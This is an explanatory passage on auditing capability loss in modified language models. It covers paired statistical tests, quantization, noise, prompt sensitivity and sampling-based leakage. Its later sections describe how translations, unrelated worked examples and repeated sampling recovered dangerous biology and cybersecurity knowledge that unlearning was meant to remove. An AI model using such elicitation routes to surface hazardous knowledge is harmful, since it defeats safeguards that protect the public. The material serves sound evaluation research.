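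Suppose two developers each modify a model and test it on 1,000 questions. Both models' scores fall by two points:

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after ($b$) | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong before, right after ($c$) | 40 | 140 |
| Drop | 2 points | 2 points |
| Share of flips for the worse | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| $p$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Getting 60 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is unusual, but getting 160 or more in 300 is not. So the first developer has fairly good evidence of a decline and the second does not, although anyone who saw only the two scores would treat the models alike.

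An auditor who ignored the pairing would miss both. If the drop from 70% to 68% were measured on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, it would have a standard error (typical chance error) of about 2.1 points. With paired questions, the standard error for the first developer is only 1 point.

The calculation treats the questions as independent. If 20 questions concern the same passage and the model misreads it, all 20 answers can flip together, and $p$ will be too small.

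#### What the test found

Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, applied the test to changes that make models cheaper to run. Most of these were forms of *quantization*, which stores or processes a model's numbers with fewer bits. They ran a model with 8 billion weights on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, and one with 70 billion weights on 20,282 questions from five of them. These are some of their results, with $p$ calculated from all the questions together:

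| Change | Answers that flipped | For the worse / for the better | Drop (points) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *8-billion-weight model* | | | | |
| Same command run again | 1.3% | 163 / 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different type of chip | 2.7% | 327 / 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | 8.7% | 1,095 / 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 1,241 / 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 / 1,378 | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
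| *70-billion-weight model* | | | | |
| 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 453 / 395 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 4-bit weights | 53.1% | 9,383 / 1,380 | 39.46 | below 0.00001 |

The first two rows involve no change that should affect the answers. In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but computers round as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change one token, which can change the text that follows. Across four harmless changes of this kind, between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, and the test found no significant decline in any of the four.

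The number of flips is a poor guide to damage. The FP8 version and the version with 8-bit attention flipped almost the same share of answers, but only the second had lost accuracy. Earlier research had treated 5% of answers flipping as a sign of degradation, and an accuracy drop of up to 2 points as negligible. Those thresholds would have misclassified both versions, marking the FP8 version as degraded and the other's accuracy loss as negligible.

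Some tests look for any change in a model's answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several answers before and after a change and measure how similar they are in meaning. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups to see how often chance produces as large a difference. An auditor could use this to check whether a modification had any effect, but the result would also be positive if the model had improved.

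The 0.29-point drop in the larger model shows how sensitive the paired test can be, but the evidence for the drop is modest. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a decline if any of the three gave a $p$ below 0.05. For this drop, the values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Trying three methods raises the chance of a false positive, and none of these values would pass a strict correction, which requires a $p$ below 0.017.

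The 39-point drop is far too large to be chance, but most of it was probably not damage to the model. When the researchers spot-checked the same weights in a different program for running models, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in the first program. A tiny $p$ rules out chance but not other causes, such as a software bug.

#### How many questions an audit needs

The number of flips also determines how large a test has to be. Let $f$ be the share of answers that flip and $\delta$ the drop the auditor wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

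$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

questions. To detect a 2-point drop when 10% of answers flip takes about 1,550 questions, and when only 3% flip it takes about 460. A half-point drop with 10% flips takes almost 25,000.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the smaller model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness in its answers, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by 8-bit attention.

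The shortcut is riskier for unlearning. Quantization mostly affects answers that were already uncertain, whereas unlearning may remove a fact that the earlier version got right every time. An auditor who had dropped all the stable questions could miss that loss.

### Prediction noise and data noise

A model's score varies for two reasons, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. *Data noise* arises because the tester could have drawn another equally good set of questions. If $A$ is the model's result on a question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then

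$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(A)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x}\big(\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{x}\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction}}$$

where $x$ is the question. $\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]$ is the model's chance of answering that question correctly.

Two extreme cases show the difference between data noise and prediction noise. One model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Its score on this test never changes, but another set might contain more questions it gets right, so all its noise is data noise. Another model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its expected score is the same on any set, but its actual score varies from run to run, so all its noise is prediction noise. Both models average 50% and have a total variance of 0.25 per question.

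Which noise matters depends on the claim. If a court orders a developer to remove 40 particular facts about one person, the auditor can test all 40, and only prediction noise remains. If the claim is that model B still knows general chemistry, the questions are a sample from a much larger subject, and data noise matters too. Rerunning the same 100 questions does not measure data noise, so an auditor who estimates uncertainty only from repeated runs may be far too confident.

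Paired comparison reduces data noise. If two versions find the same questions hard, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference much the same:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, is large when the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions. This should help particularly when one version was made by lightly modifying the other.

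Averaging reduces prediction noise. If the auditor collects $K$ answers to every question and averages the results, the prediction variance falls by a factor of $K$, while the data variance stays the same. Wang illustrates the benefits with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
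|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With the weakest method, an auditor could not tell a 10-point drop in a model's score from chance. Using both improvements lowers this limit to 4 points or less, without adding questions.

Averaging repeated runs helps most when prediction noise exceeds data noise, which Wang found to be typical at ordinary temperature settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was similar, so lowering the temperature did not make a single run much more informative. Changing the prompt adds further variation, which repeated runs with one prompt cannot reveal.

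An averaged result can be a fraction, such as 7 correct answers out of 10, so the auditor cannot just count flips. The auditor can instead calculate the difference on each question and divide the average difference by its standard error. In another method, offered by Kübler and colleagues, the auditor randomly swaps the two versions' results on each question many times and checks how often the swapped data give as large a drop as the observed one.

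#### Why a model has no practice effect

A tester can average many answers from a model because the model does not remember earlier attempts. Humans, as Wang points out, "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts", so the engineer's second attempt at a word list starts with whatever she remembers of the first. Running a model on a question doesn't change its weights, so every attempt begins from the same state if the tester starts a new conversation each time. The tester therefore has no average practice gain to subtract and doesn't need a control group to estimate one.

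This holds only while the weights and the rest of the system stay fixed. A chatbot that saves notes between conversations could carry answers from one test to the next, so the auditor should switch that feature off. Training can also create something like a practice effect. If the developer's new training data include the test questions, the modified model may do better on them without knowing more about the subject, which could hide a real decline. The auditor can avoid this problem by using questions the developer has never seen.

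### Testing many subjects at once

An auditor who tests for a decline in each subject separately risks more false alarms than one who tests only the total score. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about three of the 57 subjects in MMLU would show a significant decline even if the modification had no effect.

The same problem arises with patients. *Cognitive outcomes following unilateral magnetic resonance–guided focused ultrasound thalamotomy for essential tremor* reports on 55 people who had a brain procedure to treat hand tremor. Afterwards, 24 had reliably declined on at least one test, and 24 had reliably improved on at least one. The researchers found no consistent pattern across abilities, and nobody declined on more than two tests, so much of this change could be chance.

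Surgery researchers often guard against false alarms by requiring either a combined score beyond 1.96 or at least two separate results beyond it before they count a patient as having declined. Fislage, Feinkohl and colleagues (2023), in *Preoperative thalamus volume is not associated with preoperative cognitive impairment*, applied this rule to seven test results, using 114 people who had not had surgery as controls. If the seven were independent, an unchanged person would have about a 16% chance of at least one apparent decline, but only about a 1% chance of two or more. Three months after surgery, 25 of the 212 patients who returned met the rule. The rule may miss a patient who has lost only one ability.

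Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from every benchmark and treats them as one large test. It works best when the damage is spread evenly.
- The *largest-drop test* finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of decline. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all the benchmarks to see how often chance alone would make the worst result look that bad. It works best when the damage is in one place.
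- *Fisher's method* combines the separate $p$ values from $T$ benchmarks into $-2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$, which is large when several of them are small or one is tiny. It performs reasonably well in both situations.

One version of the smaller model, with 8-bit weights, shows why the choice matters. Applying the one-sided test to each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | For the worse / for the better | $p$ |
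|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 79 / 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 17 / 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 / 26 | 0.34 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 303 / 270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 138 / 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 10 / 3 | 0.05 |
| All together | 577 / 549 | 0.21 |

The pooled test shows no significant decline, partly because almost half of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, where the model did slightly better. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method both give a $p$ of about 0.01, mostly because of the drop on GPQA. It is still uncertain whether the model really lost ability on graduate-level questions, because only 21 answers flipped. An auditor could settle this by testing the model on more questions of the same kind.

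The largest-drop test comes closest to the DSM-5 criterion of decline in "one or more domains", but its result depends on how the auditor groups the questions. If model B has forgotten only organic chemistry, the loss will stand out when organic chemistry is its own category, but may disappear in a broader "science" category. The pooled result is the same for any grouping. An auditor who chose the categories after seeing the flips could group chance losses together and make them look like a real decline, so the auditor has to choose the categories beforehand.

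### Showing that little was lost

A $p$ above 0.05 does not show that a modification did no harm, because a test with too few questions will nearly always give a $p$ that high. Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy.

Drug trials assess this kind of claim with a *non-inferiority* test. Researchers who want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one first choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and then have to show that the true loss is probably smaller. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so a small or careless study makes the claim harder to support.

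For a model, the auditor can calculate an upper limit for the loss:

$$\text{upper limit} = \frac{b-c}{N} + 1.645 \times \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

The number 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit. If the upper limit is below the margin, the developer has shown that any loss is acceptably small. Suppose model B's developer promised to lose no more than 3 points of general chemistry, and the measured drop is 2 points:

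| Questions | For the worse / for the better | $p$ for a decline | Upper limit | Shown to be within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 / 4 | 0.38 | 7.2 points | No |
| 1,000 | 60 / 40 | 0.03 | 3.6 points | No |
| 10,000 | 600 / 400 | below 0.001 | 2.5 points | Yes |

With 100 questions, the developer could truthfully report "no significant decline" even though the model may have lost 7 points. With 10,000 questions, the decline is clear, but the developer has still kept the promise. The formula is only approximate for the smallest test, which has just ten flips.

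In Amazon's results, the upper limit on the loss is about 0.3 points for the harmless FP8 version of the smaller model, which strongly supports a claim of almost no loss. For the version with 8-bit attention, the limit is about 1.1 points. That version had certainly declined, but a user who can tolerate a loss of 2 points could still accept it in return for faster answers.

No formula can supply the margin. The developer and the auditor have to agree on it for a particular use, before the test.

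Claims about every subject are even harder to support. MMLU has about 280 questions per subject. If 10% of the answers flip, the upper limit on the true drop is about 3.1 points, even for a subject with no measured drop. A developer with a 3-point margin would therefore need more questions, or several answers to each one, to show that a typical subject stayed within that margin.

### Control modifications

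Once an auditor has found a real decline, the developer may want to know the cause. Any further training can disturb what a model has learned, so the decline might have little to do with the material the developer tried to remove.

In surgery studies, controls can differ from patients in more than the operation. Yu and colleagues used the patients' spouses as controls. The spouses took the tests twice, so the comparison accounted for practice, but they did not have an operation, an anaesthetic, a week of pain or strong painkillers. The comparison can show that patients did worse than their spouses, but not which of these experiences was responsible. Fislage and colleagues' controls were similar to the patients in age and sex, but had fewer other illnesses.

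Model developers can make a much closer control. They can load a second copy of the pre-modification checkpoint and give it the same amount of training, with the same settings, on neutral text. This is a *control modification*. Suppose model B scored 81% on general chemistry before unlearning and 75% afterwards, and the control copy, trained on cookery articles, scores 79%. The 6-point decline then divides into two parts:

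$$81 - 75 = \underbrace{(81-79)}_{\text{training in general}} + \underbrace{(79-75)}_{\text{unlearning nerve agents}} = 2 + 4$$

The developer could reduce the 2 points by training more gently, for instance with smaller weight updates. The other 4 points suggest that the method is removing other chemistry knowledge along with knowledge of nerve agents, so the developer might need a better retain set.

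The choice of control affects the result. Cookery articles contain some chemistry, and ordinary training on any text differs from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. If the unlearning method used gradient ascent, a closer control would apply gradient ascent to the cookery articles too, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the subject it targeted.

One control copy may not be enough, because training involves chance. Developers usually feed in the data in random order, and two runs that differ only in such details can produce models with different abilities. Wang compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than question-level noise alone would predict, and on another, fewer did.

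A significant difference between model B and its control copy shows that the two sets of weights differ in ability, but another run of the same unlearning method might do less damage or more. To attribute the difference to the method, the developer has to repeat both the unlearning and the control training several times and compare the two groups of models. An auditor who only needs to decide whether this version of model B is fit to release can skip the repeats, because customers will use only these weights.

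## Lost capability or a low score: prompting and sampling

A model's score can drop by far more than chance would explain even when the model has lost no knowledge. The modified version may still be able to answer the same chemistry questions as before, but only with a different prompt or only on some attempts.

### Performance and capability

*Performance* is a model's score with one particular prompt and sampling setting. *Capability* is the score that reasonable *elicitation* can bring out. Elicitation means using prompts, examples, repeated samples or training to get a model to show what it can do. The retired engineer might perform badly on a memory test because she left her hearing aid at home, but she will do better once she can hear the questions.

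If $s(m, e)$ is the score of model $m$ under test conditions $e$, and $E$ is the set of conditions the tester is prepared to try, then

$$\text{capability}_E(m) = \max_{e \in E}\; s(m, e)$$

A claim about capability therefore depends on $E$, and a tester who tries only one prompt has measured only performance.

How a model is tested can greatly change its score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites testers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on some agentic tasks, elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version.

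### Three ways to compare two versions

An auditor can handle prompts in three ways when comparing a modified model with its baseline:

- The *same-prompt comparison* gives both versions identical prompts and settings. It measures the change that users will notice if they carry on as before.
- The *best-prompt comparison* gives each version whichever prompt suits it best. It comes closer to measuring a change in capability.
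- The *equal-effort comparison* also fixes the size of the search, so that each version gets the same number of prompts, samples and hours of work.

Suppose model B's developer tests it on general chemistry before and after unlearning, with four prompts:

| Prompt | Before | After | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Instruction to reply with one letter | 82% | 61% | 21 |
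| Five worked examples | 85% | 74% | 11 |
| Question reworded in everyday language | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Best prompt for each version | 85% | 78% | 7 |

The loss is 40 points with the plain question and 7 points with the best prompt for each version. The two figures are related:

$$\underbrace{80-40}_{40} \;=\; \underbrace{(85-78)}_{7} \;+\; \underbrace{(78-40)}_{38} \;-\; \underbrace{(85-80)}_{5}$$

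A good prompt adds 38 points to the modified version's score but only 5 to the earlier version's. So 33 points of the 40-point gap between them come from the modified version's greater dependence on the prompt, and the other 7 are a loss that none of the four prompts reverses.

For a laboratory whose software sends plain questions, the 40-point loss is real, at least until someone rewrites the prompts. For a developer, the 7-point loss measured with better prompts is the better guide to how much chemistry the model has forgotten. If the questions had been about nerve agents, a loss of only 7 points would mean the unlearning had failed, because anyone who wanted the information could try the better prompts too.

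The "best" prompt is only the best one found, so the measured loss depends on how much searching was done for each version. If an engineer spent months refining prompts for the earlier version and one afternoon on the modified one, the loss would look too large. It would look too small if a researcher tried 40 prompts on the modified version but only the plain question on the original.

#### Choosing the best prompt fairly

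The highest-scoring of many prompts usually looks better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. If you toss 20 fair coins 100 times each, the coin with the most heads will typically have about 59. If you toss that coin another 100 times, you should expect about 50. Similarly, 20 equally good prompts will get different scores on a given set of questions, and the highest score will overstate how well that prompt would do on new questions.

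The remedy is to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other half. The auditor can then swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two results, so that every question contributes to the score.

This step is necessary even when both versions are tested with the same number of prompts. Luck raises the score more for the version whose answers vary more from prompt to prompt. If that is the modified version, as in the example, this hides part of the loss.

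### How far wording can move a score

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times per problem, without changing the correct answers. They then tested eight models on every wording with greedy decoding. Some of their results:

| Model and benchmark | Right on every wording | Right on the original wording | Right on at least one wording |
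|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Granite-34B-Code, MMLU | 5.8% | 46.4% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

The gap between the outer columns averaged 74.7 points across all the models and benchmarks. This doesn't show that changing the prompt can move a model's score by 75 points, because the last column uses the most successful wording for each problem, and choosing that wording requires knowing the answer. Random guessing on 21 wordings of a four-option question would produce at least one right answer 99.8% of the time. The "every wording" column is just as extreme in the other direction. A model with an independent 98% chance of answering each of 21 wordings correctly would get them all right only 65% of the time.

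The results show that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model can answer the others. But some of the failures may be due to faulty rewordings. For example, Phi-4 correctly added up the thicknesses of four books in several wordings, but replied to another that it had too little information. The part of that wording printed in the paper gives none of the thicknesses. A second language model checked that each rewording had the same correct answer as the original, but the researchers did not compare its decisions with human judgement.

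Formatting alone can change a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas and hash signs. The gap in MMLU score between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for a Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

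The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. In older measurements, too, most effects are moderate and a few are very large. For GPT-3.5, the score range across prompt formats had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures.

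Larger models' scores are not reliably steadier when the prompt changes. In the separator study, the score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights varied by 40 points on a test of common sense, compared with 29 points for the 8-billion version. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several earlier studies that found that sensitivity to prompts does not disappear with size. None of the models named here is among the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in the leading models is less certain.

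Prompt sensitivity is separate from prediction noise. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the 20 most important genes from a list, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Some models gave very stable answers to each prompt over many runs, but their lists for the two prompts had little overlap.

If a question mark between the examples lowers the scores of both versions of model B by 30 points, the measured drop between them will still be correct. But a prompt that suits one version better than the other can distort it. An auditor can check for this by measuring the loss under several prompts and reporting all the results. In the chemistry example, the losses of 40, 21, 11 and 1 would show that no single prompt could establish whether the capability was lost.

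### Repeated sampling and leak@k

Sampling raises a similar problem even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose model B's developer has tried to remove a fact, and the fact now appears in 2% of sampled answers. It may never appear under greedy decoding, but a user who can sample repeatedly is much more likely to see it.

Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer reveals the fact. The probability that it does not is $1-p$, and if the samples are independent, the probability that none of $k$ answers reveals it is $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one revealing answer is therefore

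$$\text{leak@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 64$, this gives $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$.

| Answers sampled ($k$) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one reveals the fact | 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define the measure more generally, so that it also covers partly revealing answers. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the $j$-th answer reveals, then

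$$\text{leak@}k = \mathrm{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big]$$

This is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. To estimate it, the researchers sampled $n = 200$ answers to each question. For a yes-or-no score, if $c$ of the 200 reveal the fact, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no revealing answer. With 4 revealing answers out of 200 and $k = 64$, the estimate is 79%. Putting $p = 4/200$ into the simpler formula gives 73%, but that formula's estimates are too low on average because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises.

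#### What the study found

The researchers tested unlearning methods on three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors, and the methods had to remove 20 of them from a small Llama model. A separate model judged whether each answer contained the correct fact. These are the results at a temperature of 1:

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 29% | 64% | 84% | 89% |
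| Retrained without the 20 authors | 17% | 38% | 57% | 62% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 57% | 79% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 48% | 69% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 50% | 55% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 4% |

GradDiff is gradient ascent with added training on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that gives forgetting and retaining different priorities.

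Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retrained model's results weaken that conclusion for TOFU. This model was never trained on the 20 authors, but its 128 answers include the correct fact for 62% of the questions. The correct answers must be guesses, which are easy enough to get right when a question asks for an author's genre. NPO at $k = 128$ should therefore be compared with 62%, which it exceeds by about 12 points, while BLUR-NPO scores below 62%.

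RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. Its 4% means that the model avoids correct answers that an uninformed model would often guess. The method therefore goes too far when judged against the retrained reference, even though its result looks like the best in the table, and an attacker might notice what the model avoids.

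Averages over single answers can hide these differences. With NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers and 20.5% of sampled answers revealed the fact. These averages are close because two changes nearly cancelled out: sampling raised the rate from 0% to 10.7% on questions where the greedy answer had not revealed the fact, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on questions where it had.

The second benchmark, MUSE-News, has 100 questions about BBC news articles. The score is the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's reply. From $k=1$ to $k=128$, it rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE combined with NPO. Even after RULE combined with NPO, the model could still produce much of the correct wording.

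Some of these apparent leaks are also guesses. One question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. NPO produced 669 within 64 attempts, but so did a model retrained without the article. Other leaks are harder to explain as guesses. One model was supposed to forget that a driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. It gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but once it had produced the 4, it gave the later digits probabilities above 0.6. Greedy decoding would miss such an answer because the first digit is unlikely.

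The third benchmark, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used its biology section. Leak@k is hard to interpret on these questions because eight random guesses include the right letter 90% of the time, so the researchers also asked for answers in the model's own words. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that steers internal activity toward a random direction, revealed more as the number of samples grew. The NPO model wrote gibberish. On the multiple-choice test, it had stayed at 26% however many samples the researchers drew, and when they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90% of the time.

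Leakage also depended on *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a cut-off. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.44 and the cut-off is 0.2, only that token can appear, as in greedy decoding. On TOFU, repeated sampling revealed little more at a cut-off of 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. With no cut-off, leakage rose even at a temperature of 0.2. An auditor should therefore use the least restrictive settings that users can choose.

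#### The earlier probabilistic evaluation

The study builds on work by Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, who asked how likely the next sampled answer is to leak information. They tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. They also sampled many answers to each question, checked them for the relevant keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the chance of a leak. That limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

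An upper limit is not an estimate of the leak rate, and it depends heavily on the number of samples. Suppose that none of $n$ sampled answers leaks. If the true leak rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 clean answers, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3%. At that rate, a user with 64 attempts would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 10%, an auditor would need about 1,820 clean answers to that one question.

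Leak@k accounts for repeated attempts, which the earlier measures leave out. As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues also proposed training the model to give less varied answers about the forget set. In the later TOFU tests, NPO with this added training leaked slightly more than ordinary NPO at every $k$.

The right value of $k$ depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone trying to guess a password can test all 64 candidates, but a student who gets 64 different boiling points for a chemical cannot tell which one is right. For the student, the model has lost nearly as much capability as the single-answer score suggests.

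### Worked examples and reworded questions

Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested whether changing the prompt could bring back knowledge that two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU (which uses gradient ascent), appeared to have removed. They applied both methods to two chatbot models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some experiments targeted biology in general, and others targeted the dangerous biology or cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP covers.

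They then tried about 40 prompts on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts began with five answered questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics. In others, the researchers translated the question, turned it into a poem or a conversation, replaced technical terms with common words, or put filler text in front of it. These are some of the results:

| Target, model and method | Original model | After unlearning, plain prompt | After unlearning, best prompt | Most effective prompt |
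|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | Five chemistry examples |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | Five law examples |
| Dangerous biology, Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | Hindi translation |
| Dangerous biology, Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | Five arithmetic examples |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | Farsi translation |

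The paper highlights increases of up to 1,750%. The largest is in the last row, but the resulting score of 17.8% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. All the scores after unlearning with the plain prompt are also below 25%, because the models often failed to choose any of the four options. A prompt that only got a model to guess would therefore have raised its score.

The models' accuracy on the questions they did answer is better evidence. The Llama model that had unlearned biology through LLMU got 57% of these right with the plain prompt and 64% with the chemistry examples. Much of its biology knowledge had evidently survived. The figures for RMU were 34% and 42%, closer to guessing, so RMU may have removed more of the knowledge or hidden it better from these prompts.

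The design makes the remaining losses look smaller than they probably were. The researchers picked the best of about 40 prompts and reported its score on the same questions they had used to pick it. They also gave the original models only the plain prompt, although worked examples might have raised those scores as well. Putting equal effort into prompting both sets of models would correct both problems.

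The unlearning also did general damage. After Llama unlearned dangerous biology through LLMU, its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a chatbot follows instructions and helps users, fell from 8.07 to 5.17. Some of the MMLU loss may have been intended, since the test includes biology. The researchers ran MMLU with plain prompts only, so they could not tell how much knowledge outside biology was gone and how much had become harder to reach. Further training on ordinary web text brought the biology scores back to about their original level, which suggests that the methods had mostly blocked access to the knowledge.

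These experiments date from 2024, and researchers have since developed stronger methods. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU in 2025, biology knowledge also reappeared, this time through sampling. RULE, a response to that weakness, has low leak@k scores on TOFU. Those scores come from repeated attempts at the benchmark's own questions, so the information might still leak if the questions were translated into Hindi.

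### When users think a chatbot has got worse

Users of public chatbots often report a decline but usually cannot tell whether the weights, the prompt or the servers have changed. Two well-known cases had different explanations.

#### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users who already suspected that ChatGPT had got worse took this as proof.

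Chance cannot explain a 95-point drop, but the choice of questions can. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was not. If each version ignored the number completely and kept to its usual guess, the full results would look like this:

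| Version | 500 primes | 500 other numbers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (says "prime" 97.6% of the time) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June (says "prime" 2.4% of the time) | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

Neither version could do the task, so there was no ability to lose. GPT-4's apparent decline at writing code had a similar explanation. The June version added text around its code, and the test counted an answer as wrong unless the whole reply would run as a program. Nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

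Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. They expected this because they believed that models acquire capabilities during the first stage of training and that later fine-tuning mostly affects which ones they display. An auditor cannot rely on that expectation after unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge.

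The change in behaviour still mattered to users. A company's software could stop working if it depended on GPT-4's old way of replying. As Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, hearing that the model still has the ability is little comfort if you need a new prompt to use it.

#### Faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. The problem was real, but it was not in the weights. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) attributed the complaints to bugs and denied that the company ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the choice of tokens, and the third was an error in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's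 chips.

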